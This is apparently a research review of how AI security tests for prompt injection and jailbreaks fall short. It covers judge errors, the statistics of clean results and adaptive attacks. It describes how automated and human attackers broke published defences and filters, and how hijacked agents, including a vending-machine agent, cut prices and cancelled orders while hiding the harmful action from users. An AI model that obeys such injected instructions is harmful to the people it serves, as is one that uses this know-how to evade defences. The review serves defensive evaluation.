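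Brokman and colleagues also labelled more than 1,000 responses by hand to check the scanners' judges. In the worst case, garak's judge made mistakes on 37% of the attacks. The scanners that used language models as judges, PyRIT and Giskard, were more reliable overall than those that searched for words or patterns. Some of the published error margins are hard to interpret, though. One is 0.01% for a set of 310 prompts, where a single mistake would be 0.3%. The versions tested date from the second half of 2024, and the tools have changed since.

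One judge classed a response as a refusal because it contained the word "unethical", although the model had just said it was willing to produce unethical content. Another missed a successful jailbreak because the model had left out a colon. A language model acting as a judge recognised that half of an answer was harmful but passed it because the other half was a refusal. In another test, a model correctly refused to help with hacking, but the judge marked it down for not offering a way to report problems, a requirement that the scanner had invented.

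Brokman and colleagues propose a minimum accuracy for the judge. If a scanner's judge fell below it for some type of vulnerability, the scanner would not qualify to test for that type, even if its library contained the attacks. A sufficiency criterion could easily adopt this rule, although accuracy alone would be a weak requirement where attacks rarely succeed.

### Judges built for the job

Developers have since trained models specifically to recognise harmful answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests four of these judges on answers from four open models under five kinds of attack, and compares their verdicts with 6,642 human labels. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Their accuracy also depended on which model had written the answer. For plain requests, one judge was right 45% of the time on answers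 from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on answers from the larger Gemma model.

The title's comparison to a coin flip applies to a difficult selection of answers. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up the budget. On a normal mix of answers, the four judges would probably score much better. The labels also show that people usually disagreed with the judge that did the flagging, since they considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers (22%) harmful. The paper mistakenly gives 22% as the share of harmless answers.

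False alarms matter most when an attacker makes many attempts. The Best-of-N attack sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. If a judge flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 harmless answers is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. In one comparison, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, which moves Best-of-N from the highest rate to the lowest. That correction ignores successes the judge missed, so it may lower the rates too much. The paper also recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

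Using a panel of judges doesn't always correct their errors. For some types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, presumably because they had learned similar biases. Newer judges can also disagree with each other. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, used two recently released judges to score attacks on the same target models, and their success rates differed by about 30% for two of those models.

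Some disagreement comes from the definition of success. Labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model had gone along with the request, even if its instructions would not work. Lempinen and colleagues asked whether the answer could realistically help someone commit a crime. A model that gave useless instructions would count as a success for the attacker only under the first definition. Improving the judge would not remove this difference, so a criterion has to specify a definition before anyone can measure a judge's accuracy.

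### Faults that readers cannot see

Even with good attacks and a good judge, the software that connects them can produce a wrong number that looks perfectly normal. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, document this in their own work. They were checking five safety benchmarks on two models by editing the questions and observing whether the scores changed when they should. Along the way they found five types of fault that a reader could not have detected from the results:

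- Edits that never reached the model. One type of edit changed a field that the scoring program did not read, so the model received the original question every time.
- Answers that the program could not read. On one benchmark it extracted an answer from only 44% of responses and marked the other 56% wrong.
- Scoring that did not match the benchmark's design. A score of 0.99 looked like near-perfect fairness, but the program had the answer key backwards, and the model was choosing the stereotype almost every time.
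- Confidence intervals that treated each question and its edited version as unrelated, so the width of the interval was unreliable.
- A measure that rewarded change on a benchmark where a fair model's answers should stay the same.

They introduced one scoring fault while repairing another. The new code looked for two words among the model's 50 most likely next words, usually found neither, and fell back on the same default answer. They noticed only when they inspected the raw scores.

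This is a single case study of benchmarks that involve no attacker. Li and colleagues classify none of their ten combinations of model and benchmark as confirmed, but they could not have confirmed any, because they had not yet fully implemented two of their six checks. Still, the same faults could easily occur in a security test. A suite may count an attack as failed when the search never found the planted document, or record "no success" whenever it can't parse the judge's output. Both faults make the system look more secure than it is, so the company has little reason to look for them.

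Li and colleagues want anyone who offers benchmark results as evidence to publish a log of the faults they found, with each fault's effect on the results and the test that would catch it if it came back. Publishing the verdict on every case would also help. Lempinen and colleagues did this, so readers can recount the results and find that Qwen 3 32B had nine alarms without the helper, not the eight given in the summary. The error lowers one rate from 36% to 32%, which hardly matters here, but readers could not have found it from the rates alone.

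## What a clean result proves

Suppose the company adds a filter to the payroll assistant to catch hidden instructions, then reruns the suite. It plants 520 documents, and no payroll record leaves the company. A test run in which no attack succeeds is called a clean result. Even if the judge made no mistakes, a clean result doesn't show that attacks never work. An assistant that leaked a record once in every 1,000 attempts would pass the same test 59% of the time.

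### The rule of three

If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a clean result unlikely, so a clean result is evidence against a high p. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 520 attacks, the bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Statisticians call the shortcut 3/n the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The 95% confidence means that the method sets the bound too low at most 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance that this assistant's attack success rate is below 0.57%.

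Showing that a failure rate is very low takes a very large number of test runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a rate below one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion runs without a failure.

The bound also applies to a single attempt, and attackers can try again. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At a rate of 0.57%, a supplier who sends 100 invoices has a 44% chance of getting a payroll record, and one who sends 1,000 has a 99.7% chance. The assistant's true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 520 clean tests can't rule out a rate of 0.57%. To be 95% confident that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of success, the company needs about 58 clean tests for every attempt the attacker can make, or roughly 5,800 tests for 100 invoices and 58,000 for 1,000.

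### How much a clean result should change the odds

An upper bound doesn't show how much more confident the company should be after the test than before it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, addresses this by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the system is insecure and attacks succeed at a rate p₁. Under the other, it is acceptable and they succeed at a lower rate p₀. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of getting one from the insecure system divided by the chance of getting one from the acceptable system:

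Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

After the test, the odds that the system is insecure are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio Λ. A clean result is strong evidence that the system is acceptable if Λ is near 0, and no evidence if Λ is 1.

A given number of clean tests is weaker evidence of security when successful attacks are rarer. Kaur usually assumes that an acceptable system has half the attack success rate of an insecure one. If the rates are 0.5% and 1%, a run of 520 clean tests is only 0.073 times as likely with the insecure system as with the acceptable one. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance of insecurity at about 7%. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same person should only go from 50% to 44%.

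Solving for n gives the number of clean tests needed to reach a required ratio τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)].

The required ratio depends on the costs of a wrong decision. Let L be the cost of approving an insecure system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Approval makes sense when the odds of insecurity after the test are at most 1/L. Those odds are the prior odds times Λ, so Λ must be no higher than

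τ = 1 / (L × prior odds).

This threshold, τ, is a likelihood ratio, not a permitted attack success rate. If a wrong approval costs 100 times as much as a delay and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01. The company then needs 915 clean tests to rule against an attack success rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1%, and 92,097 for 0.01%.

Assessors who use the formula have to state their assumptions before testing, but they can still disagree about them. Suppose two assessors both accept L = 100 and the rates of 1% and 0.5%. One thinks the payroll assistant is four times as likely to be acceptable as insecure, and needs 639 clean tests. The other thinks it is four times as likely to be insecure as acceptable, and needs 1,190. A company in a hurry can also pick a low L, for instance by leaving out its employees' losses.

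### Which rates a test can certify

Kaur calls it false certification when a system with an unacceptable rate produces a clean result. The table gives the probability of false certification for tests of different sizes.

| True success rate | 250 tests | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
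| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

At the 1% rate in the top row, 299 independent trials keep the chance of false certification below 5%, and 458 clean trials reduce the odds of insecurity tenfold. Seven of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed have at least 299 items, and AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. Kaur therefore rejects the view that such benchmarks are worthless. A clean result on AdvBench can support a substantial claim about weaknesses that would show up once in 100 attempts, as long as the other assumptions hold.

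Kaur also argues that at this rate a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. Both favour the acceptable hypothesis, because a system with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 tests. One confirmed leak is still enough to fail the payroll assistant.

Requiring a clean result can also reject systems that deserve to pass. In 299 tests, a system with an acceptable attack success rate of 0.5% would have at least one successful attack 78% of the time. A larger test that allows a few successful attacks would better distinguish acceptable systems from unacceptable ones, but it takes more work. Kaur estimates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% rate and a 0.5% rate requires about 3,700 prompts per system. With AdvBench, the chance is 23%.

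At the bottom of the table, clean results stop being useful. If N is the largest number of independent trials anyone can afford and r is the acceptable rate divided by the insecure one, the lowest rate that a clean result can certify is approximately

p_min = −ln τ / [N × (1 − r)].

Kaur sets N at 100,000 and r at one half. With these values, p_min is about 1.4 in 100,000, even if a clean result only has to halve the odds of insecurity. For rarer weaknesses, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. The limit of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, and an automated suite could send millions of prompts. Devising millions of attacks that differ enough to count as independent is much harder.

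Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the underlying bound dates from 1983. The table's arithmetic is sound, but its success rates are assumptions based on sparse published estimates, and it doesn't show which row a given system belongs in. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the laboratory of a security company, and such companies may gain when buyers demand more rigorous tests, but anyone can check the calculations.

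### Better tests instead of more tests

The company can get stronger evidence from a test that distinguishes insecure systems from acceptable ones. Let q₁ be the chance that the test succeeds against an insecure system, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. Kaur replaces p₁ and p₀ in the likelihood ratio with q₁ and q₀.

Suppose a skilled red team breaks into 90% of insecure systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against the payroll assistant, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, so one campaign divides the odds of insecurity by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same if each prompt had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against an insecure system and a 0.05% chance against an acceptable one. If the red team broke into 85% of acceptable systems as well, its failure would divide the odds by only 1.5. Its success rate against insecure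 systems would be 90% in both cases, so that rate alone isn't enough to determine how strong the evidence from a clean result is. These are Kaur's illustrative numbers, and nobody has measured them for a real red team.

To measure q₁, the testers need a system they know is vulnerable, which Kaur calls a positive control. The company could make several copies of the assistant, give each a weakness that a supplier could exploit, and see how often the red team finds it without being told where to look. If the team never finds a planted weakness, its failure to find one in the real assistant is little evidence that the assistant is secure.

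A few controls don't establish much either. If the team finds the weakness in three copies out of three, the company can be 95% confident only that q₁ is at least 37%. If q₁ is 37% and q₀ is still 10%, a failed campaign divides the odds by about 1.4 instead of nine. Planted weaknesses may also be easier to find than real ones. The testers also need to estimate q₀, which is harder because it requires systems that everyone agrees are acceptable.

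A red team's campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 prompts, because each prompt is based on the reply to the last. To get a second independent trial, the company has to start again with a different person or a fresh random seed, without sharing anything learned in the first campaign.

### When trials are not independent

Test suites often produce hundreds of prompts from a few dozen templates. If the model resists one version of a template, it will probably resist the others, so each extra version adds less information than a new attack would. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

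D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing the number of tests by D gives the effective sample size.

Suppose the company's 520 documents come from 52 templates with ten versions each, and ρ is 0.1. Then D is 1.9, and the effective sample is about 274. Putting 274 into the zero-success formula raises the upper bound from 0.57% to about 1.1%. Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough guide and recommends modelling the families directly, for example with a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own success rate. Here, that model gives a bound of about 0.8%. In the extreme case, where families have 25 members and every member gets the same result, 520 documents count as only about 21, and the bound is 13%.

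Testers also have to be clear about what they are counting. Kaur cites Anthropic's published evaluation of its Claude 2 model, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were bad. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that sometimes fail, but not the share of responses that are bad.

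Repeating a whole test causes a similar problem. Suppose 1% of attacks on an assistant succeed, and the company runs a test of 299 attacks after each of ten repairs, none of which works. Each test has a 5% chance of being clean, so the chance that at least one of the ten is clean is about 40%. If the company reports only a clean test, readers will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

Real attackers may also keep their progress between attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which an AI agent must complete several steps in order. It reanalyses an evaluation in which the agent failed all ten attempts at each of four steps, and calculates how many further attempts at individual steps the agent could make while its chance of completing the whole task stayed below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the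 agent back to the beginning, the result is 169 attempts by an ordinary proof and 185 by a computer-assisted one. If the agent keeps each step it has completed, the result is only ten.

The same reasoning should apply to a human attacker. An intruder who has stolen a password still has it when the next step fails, so the lower figure is often more relevant. Even that figure holds only if no step becomes easier than it was in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that the tests don't check this assumption. If a single flaw opens several steps at once, multiplying their separate probabilities greatly understates the risk.

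### When real attacks differ from the test

A clean result only puts an upper bound on the success rate of attacks like the ones in the test. If all 520 documents hide their instructions in white text, the result gives no bound for attacks that hide them in a spreadsheet formula. An attacker who chooses the inputs can use a kind of attack the testers left out.

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real questions that people had put to chatbots. On a measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as close to each other as to the real questions. The benchmarks were never meant to represent ordinary use, and this result shows that they don't. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Kaur considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the benchmarks.

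Small changes in the wording of a harmful request can greatly change how often a model answers it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, they estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million tries with the original wording, and 19% of the time with the most effective rewording. A test suite that included only the original request would almost certainly have recorded a failed attack.

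### When the success rate varies

An average success rate of 1% could mean that every attack works once in 100 tries, or that one attack in 100 works every time. An attacker who picks one attack at random and repeats it 1,000 times will almost certainly succeed in the first case, but has only a 1% chance in the second. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is correct for the first case. In the second, it is correct if the attacker draws a new attack at random for every attempt, but overstates the chance of success if the attacker keeps repeating the same one.

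Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for this by giving each harmful request its own success rate. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests that work at least once in N attempts is then approximately

1 − c / N^α,

where c depends on α and β. In one of their simulations α is 0.4 and β is 4, which makes the average success rate 9%. If every request had that rate, 99% of them would work within 50 attempts. With the beta distribution, only about 66% would.

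They predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler method. Their introduction gives the error as 1.25 points, so one figure is probably out of date. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1 mini did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. A ranking based on single attempts can therefore be wrong when an attacker keeps trying.

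Such curves can't be extended indefinitely. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows that with a small set of prompts, the prediction fails once the result depends mostly on the single hardest prompt. Their shape can also depend on the attack. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) derives slow growth for attacks that shift the model's behaviour slightly, and a much faster, exponential approach to 100% for strong attacks.

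A single refusal is also weak evidence that a model will refuse the same request again. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most predictable answer to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers per request. The judge may have misclassified some harmless answers as harmful. In a similar experiment, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests gave an apparent success rate of 100% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, and 50% when a language model assessed the answers. The paper does not establish how many of the extra successes were incoherent text that the judge wrongly accepted.

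### What to report with a clean result

Kaur proposes a template for reporting clean results, to be completed separately for each type of harm. The table shows the template's main fields filled in for the payroll assistant, using the 52 document families described above.

| What to report | Payroll assistant |
|---|---|
| Type of harm and threat model | Supplier hides instructions in a document to obtain payroll records |
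| Procedure and unit of trial | Automated scan; one planted document |
| Trials, successes and samples per trial | 520, 0 and 1 |
| Correlation and effective sample size | 0.1 within families of ten; about 274 |
| 95% upper bound | 0.57% if independent; about 0.8% allowing for families |
| Required likelihood ratio | 0.01, from L = 100 and even prior odds |
| Success rates against insecure and acceptable systems | Not measured; 1% and 0.5% assumed |
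| Achieved likelihood ratio | 0.07 if independent; roughly 0.25 with the effective sample |
| Strongest claim | At these assumed rates, the odds of insecurity have at least halved |

On these assumptions, the assistant misses the required ratio by a wide margin, even though no attack succeeded. The full template also covers how closely the test inputs resemble those in real use, how results change when testers reword the attacks, and how the system performs against types of attack that are new to it. A developer should disclose if the rate it cares about is probably too low for any feasible test to measure.

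Most of this takes little extra work because the developer already has the data. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None gave the correlation between trials.

### Estimating what testing has not found

The zero-success bound uses only the number of tests. Some methods also use what happened during the tests, such as how often the system did something new.

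*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts the Good–Turing estimator from ecology to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer sends huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to look for vulnerabilities. An ecologist who keeps catching insects of species that have appeared only once has probably missed many more species. The estimator takes the fraction of observations whose species has appeared exactly once as the chance that the next observation will belong to an unseen species. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same definition.

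If a fuzzer runs a million inputs and 50 of them each take a path through the program's code that no other input took, the estimated chance that the next input will take a new path is 50 in a million. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) treats this estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose an error when the fuzzer has found none so far, because any error would then be new. Most new paths are harmless.

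Böhme tested these estimators on six security-critical open-source programs, in 8.2 months of fuzzing in total. The estimators had fairly low bias and became more accurate as the fuzzer ran, even though it chose new inputs partly based on earlier ones, which breaks the assumption of random sampling. The result applies to the inputs this fuzzer would generate and the errors its detector can recognise. An attacker with a different tool may be much more likely to find an error.

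Attacks on language models don't divide into species as clearly as paths through code do. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing estimates to machine learning systems in use, notes that someone first has to define the categories. The company will always seem to have many kinds of attack left to find if it counts every paraphrase as a new one, and will seem to have finished after the first success if it puts all hidden instructions in one category.

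Testers also like to check their results as they go and stop when the numbers look good, which invalidates an ordinary confidence bound. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance of an unseen kind of failure, and its bound remains valid whenever the tester stops. On records of real coding agents, it was tighter than a Good–Turing bound that allowed for repeated checks, and tighter even than one that didn't.

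The basic method assumes that test tasks are drawn independently from the tasks the system will meet in use. An extension allows for test tasks from a different distribution and an imperfect automated judge, but the deployment distribution must still be fixed. This suits accidental failures better than attacks, because an attacker can deliberately look for unusual inputs. The bound also leaves out kinds of failure that testers have already seen, on the assumption that the developer has fixed them or planned for them. The company can't assume this for prompt injection, so it has to add the risk from known attacks back in.

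Testers can use the model's own probabilities to estimate how likely rare harmful answers are. A query that has not yet produced a harmful answer may have a one in ten or a one in a billion chance of doing so, and a plain count treats these alike. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this chance for each query in a small test set. It then fits a line to the ten highest values, after a logarithmic transformation, and extends the line to predict the chance for the most dangerous query in a much larger set. This is similar to estimating a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

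When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their forecasts of the most dangerous query in this part of the study, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. That margin is wide for a pass mark, but a developer could still learn that a problem is likely to appear in use even if testing has found none. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes less computation than the probability of any harmful answer. The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source, and the study did not cover attackers who adapt their queries to the model.

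Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to each query. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered one. An answer that the original was 1,000 times less likely to give counts as one-thousandth of a success. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from plain sampling, and could measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The experiments covered single questions and answers, not agents with tools. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so the company can't use it on a model that it reaches only through a supplier's interface. The supplier could run it and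 publish the estimates.

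## Why passing a fixed test does not show resistance to an adaptive attacker

The payroll assistant passed its test, but that result covers only attacks that resemble the 520 test documents. A supplier who wants payroll records could try a different kind. An adaptive attacker, human or automated, changes the attack in response to the defence.

1. A fixed suite contains only attacks that its authors knew about, and variations on them.
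2. An attacker can study or probe the defence and search for an attack that the suite lacks.
3. Such an attack exists, at a price that a real attacker would pay.
4. Whoever finds it can use it again, often against other systems.
5. A low attack success rate on the suite therefore puts no upper limit on an adaptive attacker's success.

Step 1 is true of any fixed list. Steps 2 to 4 are empirical, and any of them could be false for a particular system. For example, an assistant without an email tool can't send an email, however a supplier words his invoice. The supplier may also be unable to see what the assistant did with his document, which makes it harder to search for an attack that works. A bad score still matters, because a system that fails a fixed suite is insecure against anyone who can copy a known attack.

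### Attacking published defences again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of them, the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Such reports usually rely on fixed lists of attacks or on general-purpose attack programs not adjusted to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues had a program propose attacks, score the target's responses, keep the most promising attacks and base the next batch on them. In one version, a language model rewrote the best attacks so far. In another, the researchers trained the attacking model with reinforcement learning. A third used the target's internal calculations to find changes to the text that would help. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition to break some of the defences. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they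 thought most likely to work, and checked all the attacks by hand.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markings in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Training the model on known attacks | StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers | 100%, 96% and 100% |
| A separate filter for inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
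| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 76% or 95% for MELON |

On the AgentDojo benchmark, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. All three defenses would have looked secure to a company that ran only those attacks.

MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls again. The search program succeeded 76% of the time without a description of the defence, and 95% of the time with a full one. Keeping the design secret helped a little, but not enough to make the defence work.

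These results are strong evidence that the attacks exist but weaker evidence that a real attacker could carry them out. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in the filter tests, access to the filter's confidence score. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the table doesn't rank the defences.

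*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a smaller experiment. It tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks using some of the tasks in a simulated office, then tried them on the remaining tasks. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging environments, so an attacker may not need detailed knowledge of the system.

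CAISI also tried five malicious tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. The rise would have been larger if every attack had the same chance of success, so an attacker who fails repeatedly would do better to change the attack than to resend it.

### Competitions and reused attacks

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and showed no sign of it in its reply to the user.

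Participants broke every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even with the lowest rate, Opus 4.5 was broken in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the participants didn't seem to be running out of attacks.

Participants had an easier task than most real attackers would, because they could read the agent's conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. They also spread their effort unevenly across models and scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues therefore warn against treating the success rates as estimates of how often real attacks succeed.

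The competition's organisers also tested whether attacks could be reused, by rerunning 2,679 successful ones against all the models. Of these, the 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. These figures may exaggerate how well attacks transfer, because participants could adapt a successful attack on one model for use on another. Still, someone who spends heavily on an attack against the best-defended model may get working attacks on many others at no extra cost.

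Developers can also learn from collected attacks, which makes the collection less useful as a test. The organisers have run new rounds of the competition, the latest in August 2026 according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that by autumn 2026, attacks carried over from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in the 2025 collection, and that the one apparent success was a scoring mistake. Both teams went on to find new attacks that worked, so testing these models only with the old attacks could give the false impression that prompt injection was nearly solved.

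### Measuring attacker effort

If skilled attackers can break almost every system, reporting how much effort an attack took is more useful than reporting whether it succeeded. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that its experts had found universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of harmful request, for every system they had tested. On requests about biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later.

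Both models would have got the same result on a simple pass-or-fail test, although finding an attack on the later one took about 40 times as much work. Someone setting a threshold could use this measure of effort. For example, the payroll assistant must withstand several weeks of skilled work, so it would fail if an attack took only seven hours to find.

However, the gap between ten minutes and seven hours partly reflects the difference between reusing an attack and discovering one. For the earlier model, the expert found and applied a publicly known weakness, while for the later one the team had to develop a new method. If somebody published that method and the developer did nothing, the later model might also take only minutes to break.

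A successful attack also puts an upper limit on the effort needed to break a system, but a buyer wants a lower limit. Seven hours was enough for this team, but a better or luckier one might have needed only two. A failed attempt is some evidence for a lower limit, though only for attackers with similar skills and access.

One measurement is also very imprecise. If break-in times follow an exponential distribution, as they appeared to in the Chalmers experiment with students, a single time of seven hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of about 2 to 280 hours. A standard based on how long experts take to break in would need several independent attempts, as well as rules for how skilled the experts must be and what they may know beforehand.

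A good figure for one kind of request does not apply to every kind. UK AISI found that jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biological misuse, and that some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks. The figures cover models released up to October 2025, so they do not show how long current systems would withstand attack.

The effort needed to find an attack matters more when the defender can block attacks quickly. If a developer hosts its own model and blocks a published attack within a day, other attackers have only that day to copy it before they must find another. Developers can't withdraw model weights that people have already downloaded, so an attack on an open-weight model can keep working indefinitely. A test report should therefore include the time needed to find the attack, the time needed to repeat it, and the time the defender took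 to block it.

### Automating the adaptive attacker

Supporters of automated testing can accept this evidence and still dispute that automation has reached its limit. Nasr and colleagues used programs to break most of the 12 defences they tested. They exposed a weakness in fixed lists of attacks, but a test suite can also include a program that searches for new ones. On a selected subset of cases in their 2025 tests, human participants collectively succeeded every time, while the search program succeeded 69% of the time. But automated attackers have improved quickly since then.

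Wallace and colleagues trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against several defending models at once. The training rewarded GPT-Red for hijacking a defender and rewarded the defenders for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. GPT-Red then attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios from the 2025 competition and succeeded more often than the human participants had.

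GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. If a supplier attacking the payroll assistant could build a good enough copy of it, he could practise on that and wouldn't need to see how the real assistant reacted to each invoice.

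Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used existing models as attackers without training them for the task. Eight teams of two agents worked on each of 100 scenarios, sharing notes and looking at one another's best attempts. The teams tried to make the target call a particular tool unrelated to the user's request. The table shows in how many of the 100 scenarios each attacker succeeded.

| Attacker and maximum attempts per scenario | Against Kimi K3 | Against Gemini 3.8 Flash | Against Gemini 4 Argon |
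|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 | 91 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 | 93 | 27 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 150 | 95 | 66 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 320 | 99 | 90 | 34 |

Another table in the paper gives Gemini 3.8 Flash a success rate of just under 1% against Argon instead of zero, which makes little difference here. A tester who used one of the weaker attackers against Argon would have seen no successful attacks. By the zero-success formula, 100 trials without a success give an upper bound of about 3% on the success rate. A stronger attacker succeeded in 13% of the same scenarios with the same number of attempts, and in 34% with about twice as many.

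The experiment also supports the claim that attackers can reuse what they learn. When Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without stored strategies, it succeeded in 65 scenarios, with up to 150 attempts at each. When it could save each successful strategy for later scenarios, it succeeded in 95.

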